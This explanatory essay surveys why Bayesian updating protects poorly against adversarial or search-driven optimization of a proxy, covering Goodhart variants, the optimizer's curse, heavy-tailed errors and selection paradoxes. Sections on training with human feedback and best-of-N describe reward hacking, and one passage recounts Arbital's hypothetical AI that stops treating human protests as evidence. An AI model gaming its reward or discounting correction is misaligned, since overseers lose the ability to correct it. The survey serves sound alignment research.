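# Why Bayesian reasoning protects poorly against adversarial optimization of a proxy

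## What does a Bayesian reasoner assume about where its data come from?

Bayesian inference treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them in light of evidence. A reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, sees some data, and shifts probability toward the hypotheses under which those data were likely. Combined with a rule for choosing actions, the method becomes Bayesian decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the dominant theoretical model for analysing decisions.

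Some researchers have hoped that Bayesian reasoning also protects a decision maker against a badly chosen target. Often nobody can measure what the decision maker wants, so a measurable score stands in for it, and a person or program then looks for whatever scores highest. The hope is that a reasoner who keeps track of its uncertainty about the score should discount implausibly high scores. Whether it does depends heavily on what it assumes about where its data come from.

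### Updating and choosing

The reasoner's beliefs before the data are its prior. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and the posterior is what the reasoner believes after combining the two. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, Bayes' rule reads

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e),

where dividing by P(e) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a supplier offers a buyer a large crate of machine parts. A good crate has 5% defective parts and a bad crate has 30%. Based on past dealings, the buyer thinks this crate has an 80% chance of being good. She draws one part at random and finds it defective. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for "good" and 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 for "bad". She divides 0.04 by the sum, 0.10, and is now 40% confident that the crate is good.

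Buying a good crate earns her 100, buying a bad one costs her 200, and walking away earns nothing. Before the test, the expected value of buying was 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, so she would have bought. Afterwards it is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −80, so she walks away. Statisticians call the action with the highest expected value the Bayes action. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) points out that this action depends on the posterior only through these expected values. An attacker who wants a different decision therefore needs only to push one expected value past another, and deleting a handful of observations can do it.

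### The fixed-process assumption

Suppose instead that the supplier chooses the ten parts, and all of them are sound. If the buyer updates as before, each sound part multiplies the odds of a good crate by 0.95/0.70, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 21. Her odds rise from 4:1 to about 85:1, so she is nearly 99% sure the crate is good. But a large bad crate also holds plenty of sound parts, and a supplier who wants the sale will find ten of them in either crate. The true probability of seeing ten sound parts was therefore 1 under both hypotheses, so the parts don't tell her which crate she has, and she should still be at 80%.

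The buyer's arithmetic was correct, but her likelihood described a random draw that never took place. The usual likelihood for many observations is a product with one factor per observation, and each factor depends on the hypothesis and that observation. No factor accounts for someone who studies the buyer's model and then chooses which observations she sees. The likelihood therefore relies on the fixed-process assumption that the data come from a process that does not respond to the reasoner's beliefs or to the errors in its model. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) describes this as the traditional assumption of statistics that unknown parameters completely determine how the data arise. It calls a reasoner "oblivious" if neither its prior nor its likelihood allows for an adversary. Naveiro and colleagues call the assumption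 of benign data "foundational but fragile".

The selector is whoever or whatever decides which data, options or arguments reach the reasoner. The selector was chance in the first version of the story and the supplier in the second.

The standard guarantees need another condition. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, define realizability as the assumption that the prior gives at least some probability to the process generating the observations, so at least one hypothesis must be true. Statisticians call the opposite case misspecification, in which no setting of the model's parameters corresponds to the process that produced the data (*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, 2025). Strictly read, a "correctly specified" model needs both conditions. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (2021) states that the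 family of models must contain the true one and that the observations must be independent draws from it.

Hardly any real model meets that standard, but Bayesian methods often work anyway. In *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2004) remark that Bayesian inference "has never been designed to work under misspecification" but that people doing classification use it that way all the time. They constructed cases in which it performs badly. They also acknowledge that it often performs well because, under fairly broad conditions, the posterior settles near the available hypothesis closest to the truth.

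"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected difference between the log-probabilities that the true process and the model assign to data drawn from the true process. Because this is an average, a model can be close to the truth and still be badly wrong about rare data. That is tolerable while the process is fixed, since rare data stay rare, but a selector can make them common.

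Even without a selector, a Bayesian reasoner can go seriously wrong when realizability fails. Demski and Garrabrant note that it keeps a form of predictive accuracy, but its posterior may oscillate forever, events to which it gives 70% probability need not happen 70% of the time, and its estimate of even a simple quantity like a mean can be arbitrarily bad.

The supplier's trick can also be seen as a failure of realizability, since the buyer's list of hypotheses left out "the supplier chooses the parts". She could add that hypothesis, and Bayes' rule would then give her the right answer. This repair is harder when the other party is reasoning about the reasoner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal over a huge class of environments, roughly all those that a computer program could simulate. An environment that contains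 a second AIXI falls outside this class, because AIXI is not itself computable in the required sense, so any analysis that rests on realizability no longer applies. Demski and Garrabrant add that in games the realizability assumption may even contradict itself. If two people play rock-paper-scissors to win and each can predict the other better than chance, the result is something like the liar paradox.

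### Proxies and the four Goodhart effects

The true objective is what the decision maker wants, and the proxy is the measurable score that somebody optimizes in its place. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise for systems that learn from rewards. It starts from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A proxy is a score that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. The definition requires the correlation to hold only for the base policy's behaviour, but the purpose of optimizing is to depart from that behaviour.

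The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write G for the goal and M for the proxy, and imagine a regulator who permits only system states in which M reaches a threshold c. Raising c is a simple way to increase optimization pressure, which is how strongly a search selects for high proxy scores. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the link between M and G can break down.

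Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M is G plus a random error, the states with the highest M tend to have positive errors as well as high G, so their G tends to be lower than their M. The same effect causes the optimizer's curse in decision analysis. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit may track storm damage well enough in most storms but not in the worst ones.

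In causal Goodhart, the decision maker's own intervention breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain, even though the two are correlated, and a developer who builds enough windmills in one place changes the wind speeds that made the place attractive. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals who exploits the choice of proxy. The standard example, which may be apocryphal, is a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras.

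These effects often occur together, and their severity varies widely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results for increasingly strong selection when the proxy is the goal plus an error. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error (the goal has the "heavier tail"), optimizing the proxy stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, further optimization becomes pointless and then harmful. We cannot tell which of these situations applies from a correlation measured on ordinary cases.

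### An opponent and a search

Pressure on a proxy can come from an opponent, such as the supplier with the ten sound parts, who chooses inputs with the reasoner's model in mind. Security researchers distinguish between poisoning, which corrupts the data while a model is learning, and evasion, which fools the model after training.

A reasoner's data can also come from a search that the reasoner, or its designer, runs in good faith. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) describe a protein engineer who measures the fitness of some sequences, trains a model on them, and has an algorithm look for a new sequence that the model rates above all the old ones. She then needs to know whether she can trust that rating. They call this situation feedback covariate shift, because the inputs on which the model must now predict depend on the data that trained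 it, while the relation between sequence and fitness stays the same.

No one means the engineer harm, but the search selects proteins with high predictions, which include both good proteins and proteins the model overrates. *Beyond the training set* (2023) tracked a surrogate model, which stands in for an unknown function and guides this kind of search, and found that the model's error rose dramatically along the search path. It is hard to prepare for this in advance because the engineer doesn't know which designs the search will favour until she has trained the model that guides it, which *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) describes as a chicken-and-egg dilemma.

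A model that is accurate on average may be no help in finding a function's minimum. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review several theorems that show this. One concerns a class of convex functions (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) that take values between 0 and 1. An algorithm can learn these functions to a small average error from a moderate number of random samples, and anyone with full access to such a function can minimize it efficiently. Yet no algorithm with only a polynomial number of samples can guarantee a value much closer than 1/2 to the minimum. The samples determine the function's value almost everywhere but not the location of its minimum. A Bayesian with the right prior would at least be uncertain about that location, while one with a slightly wrong prior might name it confidently and be mistaken.

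Whether an opponent or a search selects the data, the selection depends on the errors in the reasoner's model. An opponent looks for these errors to exploit them, while a search finds them because an upward error raises a score just as real quality does. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) adopts the finding from work on reward hacking that the gap between proxy and quality widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

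An opponent and a search differ in what they can corrupt and how they react. An opponent can tamper with the evidence, so that even a good model of untampered data yields a bad likelihood. The protein search doesn't alter the engineer's measurements, only which sequences the model has to evaluate. An opponent also adapts. If the buyer insists on drawing parts at random, the supplier may start hiding the defective ones at the bottom of the crate. A search has no intention to deceive, and its output stays fixed once it stops, so the old candidates will not change if the engineer adds a penalty for unfamiliar sequences.

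This second difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. The engineer added the penalty so that she could run the search again, and the new run will find whatever errors the penalty missed. After enough rounds of patching and rerunning, she faces something quite like an opponent who learns. A search over a rich enough set of options can also find an actual opponent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large, sufficiently rich space will inevitably contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies, and that these may appear only once the optimization is powerful enough to reach them.

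### What is in dispute

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability, so it holds for the hand-picked parts as well as for the random draw. In *bayesian inference is not what you think it is* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman treats Bayesian methods as "a way to perform better inference within a model". On that view, the supplier made the buyer's model wrong, but the buyer's inference within that model was still valid.

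The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has made a stronger case for Bayes as a defence. He argues that someone unsure of a proxy should spread probability over many candidate objectives and maximize expected value across them, and that no Goodhart problem remains if they account properly for all their uncertainty. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) agrees that this works in the ideal case. If the true objective were drawn from the prior, and the reasoner had correctly modelled everything that counts as evidence, maximizing expected value would be the best strategy and all four Goodhart effects would disappear, because the prior would already include the extreme cases and the adversaries. Demski objects that nobody can write down a prior that good. The essay also withdraws Demski's earlier claim that Bayesian estimates beat at least the regressional effect. Judged by the prior,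 such estimates are not predictably disappointing, but someone who compared them with actual outcomes might still find them too high on average.

Giving the true objective some weight in the prior does not guarantee a good choice. Suppose it has 40%, and the other 60% is on candidate objectives that are all wrong. One option scores 10 on every objective. Another scores 0 on the true objective and 17 on the rest, so its expected value is 0.6 × 17 = 10.2, and a Bayesian reasoner chooses it. That is a reasonable gamble if 40% is a well-founded estimate of the odds. But if the 40% comes from a prior chosen for convenience, a hard enough search for options like the second can lose everything the decision maker cared about.

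Armstrong replied that such losses stay limited if the true objective drops steeply whenever a key ingredient is missing, and that a massive enough set of candidates can be constructed to include the right one by definition. Demski doubted that such a set would be available in practice. Their exchange left open whether extra information of this kind removes the problem or only eases it. The buyer and the engineer, whose models may omit the selection or describe it incorrectly, are similarly unsure how much protection they still have.

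## How does searching for the best-scoring option mislead a Bayesian?

The protein engineer's search turned up designs that her model overrated. The same thing happens in a much simpler setting that involves no learning. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that if someone estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option's actual value will on average fall short of that estimate. As in regressional Goodhart, the highest estimate is usually high partly because of a positive error.

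Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimates have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error, so an analyst who picks that project will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such projects the average disappointment is about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out, and with a million it is about 4.9. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, since a better option can then win on merit, but by less than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in their *Correction to* the paper that three options spaced one standard deviation apart still bring an expected disappointment of 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed. At that spacing the analyst already picks the best option 73% of the time.

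Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that when the chosen option disappoints, the problem is an over-optimistic forecast of its payoff, and the decision itself may be fine. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The decision suffers when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes a hypothetical choice among five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions then has the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

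### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with a prior. Let the true values V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each score be S = V + noise, where the noise is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For an option with score s, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood:

P(v | s) ∝ exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(s − v)²/2) ∝ exp(−(v − s/2)²).

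The last expression is a normal curve with mean s/2 and variance 1/2, so the reasoner should expect an option to be worth half its score. More generally, if the true values have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the posterior mean is s × τ²/(τ² + σ²). Statisticians call this pull towards the prior mean shrinkage.

Among a million options of this kind, the top score averages about 6.9, but the option that earns it is worth only about 3.4 on average. A Bayesian correctly expects 3.4, while someone who takes the score at face value expects 6.9.

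The correction doesn't need to account for the number of options, because the choice depends only on the scores, and the Bayesian has already conditioned on those. The scores determine the winner, and the winner's posterior mean is its average true value over all the cases in which those scores turn up. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning". An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the chooser doesn't know the true value. She knows the score, so she can rely on the posterior mean, which is right on average for a given score.

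That argument works for any prior and any likelihood, including absurd ones, because it uses the model's own average. It applies to real outcomes only if the model does. In this example, shrinkage also corrects only the forecast. Halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so the Bayesian picks the same option as a naive maximizer. To choose differently, she has to know that some scores deserve less trust than others.

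### A million options and one small mistake

Now suppose the reasoner's model is slightly wrong. Of the million options, 999,900 are as described, but the other 100 have noise with a standard deviation of 10. The reasoner doesn't know this and halves every score.

The scores of the 100 noisy options have a variance of 1 + 100 = 101, so their standard deviation is about 10.05. The largest of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top noisy score is about 25. Almost no ordinary option scores above 7 or 8, so the winner is almost certainly noisy. The reasoner expects it to be worth about 12.6. But its correct shrinkage factor is 1/101, so its expected true value is only about 0.25. The highest-scoring ordinary option would have been worth about 3.4.

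In a small search the mistake would rarely matter, because a shortlist of 100 options drawn at random from the million has a 99% chance of containing no noisy option. The following figures come from the same model, with shortlists drawn the same way.

| Options searched | Chance that the winner is noisy | Value the reasoner expects | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
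| 1,000 | 3% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 7.7 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 12.6 | 0.25 |

More searching helps at first but then removes nearly all the benefit, even as the expected value keeps rising. Someone who had tested the method only on shortlists of 100 would have had good reason to trust it.

A reasoner who knows which options are noisy easily avoids this mistake. She estimates each option's value by dividing the noisy scores by 101 and the others by 2. Her estimate for even the top noisy option is only about 0.25, so she picks the best ordinary one.

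She does nearly as well if she knows that one option in 10,000 is noisy but not which ones. An option with a score of 3 is almost certainly ordinary. A score of 25 would put an ordinary option nearly 18 standard deviations from the mean, so an option with that score is almost certainly noisy. Between these scores, the expected true value rises to a peak of about 2.8 at a score near 5.9, then falls. Her best choice is an option that scores about 5.9, even though some 40 options score higher. Bayes' rule gives this answer without any added caution, as long as her model includes the noisy group.

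### Average error and uniform error

The faulty model's mean squared error over the million options is 0.5025, compared with 0.5000 for a model that handled the noisy group correctly. That half-percent difference would be very hard to notice in a test on typical options. But the faulty model's forecast for the option that the search chose was too high by more than 12.

Average error is the error over typical inputs, and uniform error is the largest error over all inputs. Only a bound on uniform error protects a search. Suppose the model's estimate of every option is within ε of the option's expected true value. The option with the highest estimate is then worth at most ε less than its estimate, and the truly best option is worth at most ε more than its own. Since the best option's estimate is no higher than the chosen option's, the loss from choosing wrongly is at most 2ε, however many options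 there are. If instead the average error over N options is δ, a single option can be off by as much as Nδ, so the possible error grows with the number of options searched.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a stronger version of this point for firms that use past data to choose a treatment, such as a price. In its constructed example, the analyst has an accurate, stable and calibrated model and historical data with randomly assigned treatments. The analyst also uses sample splitting, which means fitting and evaluating on separate parts of the data. The model still recommends a treatment in a region with little data, where it predicts a large benefit but the realized benefit is zero. The gap between forecast and outcome can be arbitrarily large. The example is artificial, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression behaves in much the same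 way when there are many variables.

Shrinkage can also make estimates too pessimistic. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) study online experiments at Meta that use the same data to pick the winning product change and to measure its effect. They note that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior when there is selection. In simulations from a 2026 version of the paper, a Bayesian estimate with the correct prior stayed optimal in bias, mean squared error and coverage despite the selection. When the prior was centred on zero but the true effects were larger, the Bayesian estimate shrank too much and got worse, while the raw estimates improved. Their proposed method, which gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, beat the raw estimates across the range of priors tested, but the simpler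 Bayesian estimate did better when the true effects were small.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The million-option example used only normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. Some other distributions have heavy tails, meaning the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so one extreme draw can outweigh everything else.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines a proxy that is the sum of the true utility V and an error X, and how the average of V among options scoring at least t changes as t rises. Suppose V and X are independent, X has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger technical sense), and V's tail is thinner than X's by more than a factor of t. Then the average of V among the selected options returns to its average among all options, so in the limit the search does no better than a random pick. This happens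 because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, which carries no information about V. If V and X are independent but X's tail is thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V instead grows without bound.

A Bayesian with the correct model would compute these averages, so she would expect the failure and discount the extreme scores almost entirely. A Bayesian who assumed normal noise would still halve them.

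Kwa and colleagues also study training with human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to human judgments, then train a language model to earn high reward minus a penalty for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the language model close to behaviour that the reward model scores reliably. But if the reward has a heavy tail under the original model, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence.

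For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is x⁻³. A new policy behaves as before, except that it earns rewards above one million with probability 1 in 100,000, up from 1 in 10¹⁸. This raises the average reward by more than 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the true utility has a light tail, such a small change can barely improve it. So the penalty may allow a policy with excellent reward and no real improvement in utility. This part of the argument doesn't require independence. It doesn't show that training would find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow large.

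Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent and utility is unbounded. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. Yet earlier experiments found that true quality falls when training optimizes a learned reward too hard, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails.

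Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error depends on the true value, V, which is standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The proxy, V plus the error, is unbiased at every value of V and has light tails. But very high scores come far more often from the noisy middle range than from extreme values of V, so selecting for them yields options from the middle. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting value of V at 0, but it should be 1, because a larger V within the middle range still makes a high score more likely. Either way, V stays bounded when it could have grown without limit. The million-option search failed for the same reason, since its noise was unequal even though it had no heavy tails.

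Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the discrepancy have light tails. With a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy, they give an example where further optimization does harm. The two papers measure different things, so these results don't contradict the example with the noisy middle. Majka and El-Mhamdi measure the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring options, which can vanish even while further search still raises the expected true value. In the original example with equal noise, the correlation shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, because the top scores bunch together, but the expected true value remains half the score and keeps growing.

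Experiments on choosing the best-scoring option often use best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated 162 combinations of settings. With normal errors, the winner's true value never fell as N grew to 512. With errors from Student's t-distribution, a family of heavy-tailed curves, it rose and then fell at all six tested levels of correlation between score and value, provided the tails were heavy enough (6 degrees of freedom or fewer). Higher correlation only shifted the downturn and made it milder. At 30 degrees of freedom, the theory still predicts an eventual downturn, but none appeared by N = 512, so an experimenter who stopped there could not have told this case from the one with normal errors.

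Light tails don't rule out a downturn either. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, sampling first helps and then hurts. The top wrong answer catches up with the top correct one at roughly

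n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 instead, n* is about 7. So a modest error in estimating the spread of the wrong answers can change the safe amount of search by a factor of several hundred.

One advantage of best-of-N over training against a penalty is that N samples can reach only so far into the tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, and proves that the reward achieved grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ). It concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe failure that Kwa and colleagues found possible under a divergence penalty. The condition covers some heavy tails but not power laws, so the result doesn't apply to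 the Student-t errors that produced the downturns in *Whether or Where?*.

All this is useful to a Bayesian only if she knows the tails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know them in advance for a system meant to satisfy human preferences, because nobody can write down the true goal to measure how far the proxy departs from it. That seems too strong as a general claim, since people can at least judge a sample of outputs directly, but they can learn little about the tails from a sample.

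### Can a fuller account of uncertainty remove the problem?

Armstrong hoped that someone who represented all her uncertainty about the objective would have no Goodhart problem left. The million-option example supports that hope in one respect, since the reasoner needed only to know that a small noisy group existed. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong similarly argues that uncertainty about the objective does not by itself change what an agent does. The agent knows the proxy but is unsure how the true objective differs from it. If it considers every possible difference exactly as likely as its opposite, the differences cancel and it maximizes the proxy as though it had no doubts.

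Suppose the agent also learns that maximizing the proxy would do worse on the true objective than some default policy. This rules out more than half of the possible differences and breaks the symmetry, so the agent maximizes the proxy plus the average of the remaining differences. Armstrong notes that the constraint is tighter for more powerful agents. The higher they can push the proxy, the larger the hidden loss must be for the outcome to be worse than the default.

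Commenters objected that this is a single bit of information about a single policy. The agent may just move to a very different policy that also scores extremely well for bad reasons, and the new fact would be almost no help in judging that one. Similarly, in the million-option search, if the reasoner learned that the top option was worthless and crossed it out, the next one would be noisy too, because about 25 noisy options score above the best ordinary one.

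Demski first questions whether averaging objectives solves the problem. If optimizing a somewhat wrong objective is dangerous, then so is optimizing an average of many such objectives, because the average is also somewhat wrong. It may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization pressure, but *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* regards that as a difference of degree. Maximizing expected value also doesn't strongly favour compromise between objectives. An agent that is equally unsure whether to make paperclips or staples has no reason to make some of each. It might look for an object that serves as both, but if such an object takes more than twice the resources to make as a plain paperclip or staple, the agent will put all its resources into one kind.

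Demski's calibration requirement is that no one can systematically correct a reasoner's estimates, up or down, by looking at the estimates themselves. A Bayesian is guaranteed to meet it only if realizability holds. In the million-option example, 16 or so options have a predicted value above 5. Their predictions average about 7.6 and their true values about 0.15, so anyone who checked those options would discover the fault at once. A random audit of 1,000 options, however, has less than a 2% chance of including any of them. This fits Demski's view that calibrated learning handles regressional Goodhart fairly well but extremal Goodhart much less well, because a learner can't have been corrected often on values it has rarely met. It also suggests checking the winners of a search rather than a random sample of options. For adversarial Goodhart, Demski thinks the answer must include randomized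 choice, such as picking at random from a top fraction of the options.

Armstrong agreed in the comments that realizability is needed, but also suggested that a designer needn't foresee every future problem. Because human preferences are conditional, it may be enough to define something that would recognize a problem once it arose. Armstrong also proposed combining the features people care about with a softened minimum, so that plenty of one can't make up for the loss of another. In the earlier two-option example, taking the minimum over the candidate objectives would reverse the bad choice, but only because the true objective was among the candidates.

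Demski preferred to look for help in how the candidate objectives arise. Those with substantial probability must all fit the same evidence about human preferences, so they should agree on much, and it should be hard to satisfy most of them while badly failing one. Demski thought this wasn't quite enough. The agreement comes from situations people have already judged, and a strong search tends to reach options outside those situations.

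Arbital describes how an AI system's uncertainty can stop protecting people as the system learns more. Suppose designers define human values by some formal rule about human brains, and the system is uncertain about what the rule implies but not about whether the rule is right. While it knows little about brains, it stays cautious and treats a shouted "stop" as evidence. Studying brains thoroughly later resolves its uncertainty. If the rule was subtly wrong and implies, for example, that people should receive heroin, the system is now confident in the wrong objective and no longer treats protests as evidence.

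One could add another layer: a prior over possible mistakes in the rule or in the system's own prior. A better model leaves smaller errors, and in the million-option example one extra layer was enough because that layer contained the truth. But in general the extended model is also an approximation, so maximizing its expected value still means maximizing a proxy. Arbital considers making the uncertainty so broad that it never understates the danger, but suggests that such a system might never act. Its designers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that looked safe, and a wide search would find options that looked safe but weren't.

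## When must a Bayesian model who selected the evidence?

A Bayesian with the right model needs no correction for picking the highest of a million scores. *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference*, a 1994 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, gives the general argument. A posterior already takes account of all the data. Deciding afterwards which quantity to study adds no data, so it cannot change what the reasoner should believe about that quantity. If a researcher tests 20 drugs and writes only about the one that did best, her posterior for that drug is the same as if she had chosen it in advance.

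Yet the buyer of machine parts went badly wrong by ignoring how the supplier chose the parts. The researcher saw the results for all 20 drugs, while the buyer saw only ten parts from a crate. This difference explains much of the debate about selection, but the prior matters too.

### Dawid's paradox

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it gives the right answer over many repetitions, and they agree that a method needs a correction when someone uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it. A Bayesian with a very vague prior often reports the same interval as a frequentist who made no correction. It seems odd that the same interval should be wrong for the frequentist and right for the Bayesian.

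Dawid's answer, according to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020), was to blame the prior and not the updating. Suppose a measurement Y is normally distributed around an unknown θ with variance 1, and a researcher reports it only if it is positive. If θ is 3, almost every measurement is positive and the selection hardly matters. If θ is −1, only 16% are positive, and each of those is too high by more than 1. Suppose a Bayesian expresses her ignorance with a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100. That prior puts only a 1.6% probability on θ being between −2 and 2. She is therefore almost certain, before seeing any data, that θ lies where selection does no harm, so she takes a positive measurement at face value. Without selection, this prior would have been reasonable because the data would largely determine her conclusions.

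Stephen Senn, another statistician, explains how much an ordinary prior assumes. In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), he considers ten drug compounds whose true activities come from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The measurement noise has variance 4, so Bayes' rule estimates each compound's true activity as 0.2 times its measurement. Senn simulated 500 compounds picked at random and 500 that each had the highest measurement in a group of ten. The slope of true activity against measured activity was 0.19 in the random group and 0.20 among the winners, so selection made no difference.

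The selection made no difference because the prior fixed the whole distribution of true activities. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, compares having such a prior to having already seen thousands of treatments, each measured on an enormous sample. Nine additional noisy measurements add almost nothing to that, so it hardly matters that the tenth beat them.

Real compounds in one experiment are often chemically related, and a chemist would want to learn about the whole class from its members. Senn therefore adds a second level to the prior. The class has an unknown average, and each compound varies around it. The total prior variance stays at 1, with a share γ² for differences within the class and the rest for uncertainty about the class average. In one of Senn's numerical examples the noise variance is 1/2, the best compound measures 3 and the others average 1. For ten compounds,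 Senn's formula gives these estimates for the best one:

| Share of prior variance within the class (γ²) | Estimated activity of the best compound |
|---|---|
| 0 (all compounds identical) | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.12 |
| 1 (compounds unrelated) | 2.00 |

With one compound, γ² has no effect and the estimate is always 2. Once the chemist tests a second compound, she needs a belief about γ², but she can learn little about it from a single experiment on one class. Senn calls this dependence on the prior "disturbing".

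Even here, a chemist who sees all ten measurements can ignore how the compound was selected. Her estimate depends on the other nine results, but it would be the same if she had chosen the compound at random. Someone who sees only the winning measurement must also take into account that it won. When Senn simulated related compounds, the slopes for the winners and the randomly chosen compounds no longer agreed.

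Senn gives a simpler case in which everyone must correct for the selection. A researcher takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the group with the highest mean. On average, that mean is about 1.5 standard errors too high. All ten groups come from the same treatment, so no prior over treatments can correct for leaving out the other nine.

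In a comment below Senn's 2013 article, Dawid warned that choosing the quantity of interest after looking at the data, especially by optimizing, can make the answer enormously more sensitive to the prior.

### Redrawing the parameter or only the data

*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2018) distinguishes two ways selection can work. Here π(θ) is the prior, f(y | θ) is the likelihood, and s(θ) is the probability that data generated under θ pass the selection.

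Yekutieli calls the parameter "random" if nature keeps drawing a new θ together with new data until a pair passes. The posterior is then the usual one:

P(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) × f(y | θ).

The parameter is "fixed" if nature draws θ once and then redraws only the data until they pass. The posterior is then

P(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) × f(y | θ) / s(θ).

In both cases, the data that pass have density f(y | θ)/s(θ) given θ, because dividing by s(θ) makes the probabilities of the passing values add up to one. When pairs are redrawn, values of θ that pass often are also overrepresented among the survivors. Their distribution is proportional to π(θ) × s(θ), so s(θ) cancels when this is multiplied by the density of the data. When θ stays fixed, every value of θ eventually produces data that pass, so the distribution of θ is still π(θ) and the division by s(θ) remains.

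Yekutieli illustrates the difference with university admissions. Students' abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a test adds noise with variance 1, and the university admits everyone who scores above zero. A professor meets an admitted student who scored 1. Each student took the test once, so most weak students were not admitted, and the usual estimate of this student's ability, 1/2, is right.

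Suppose instead that students may resit the test until they pass, and send in only the passing score. The mathematics is the same as in Yekutieli's fixed case. A student with ability −1 needs about 6.3 attempts on average, while one with ability +1 needs about 1.2, so the weaker student has many more chances to get a lucky score. The professor now learns nothing from the fact that a student passed, since everyone passes eventually, and only the margin above zero is informative. The estimate of ability for a student with a score of 1 falls from 0.5 to about 0.1.

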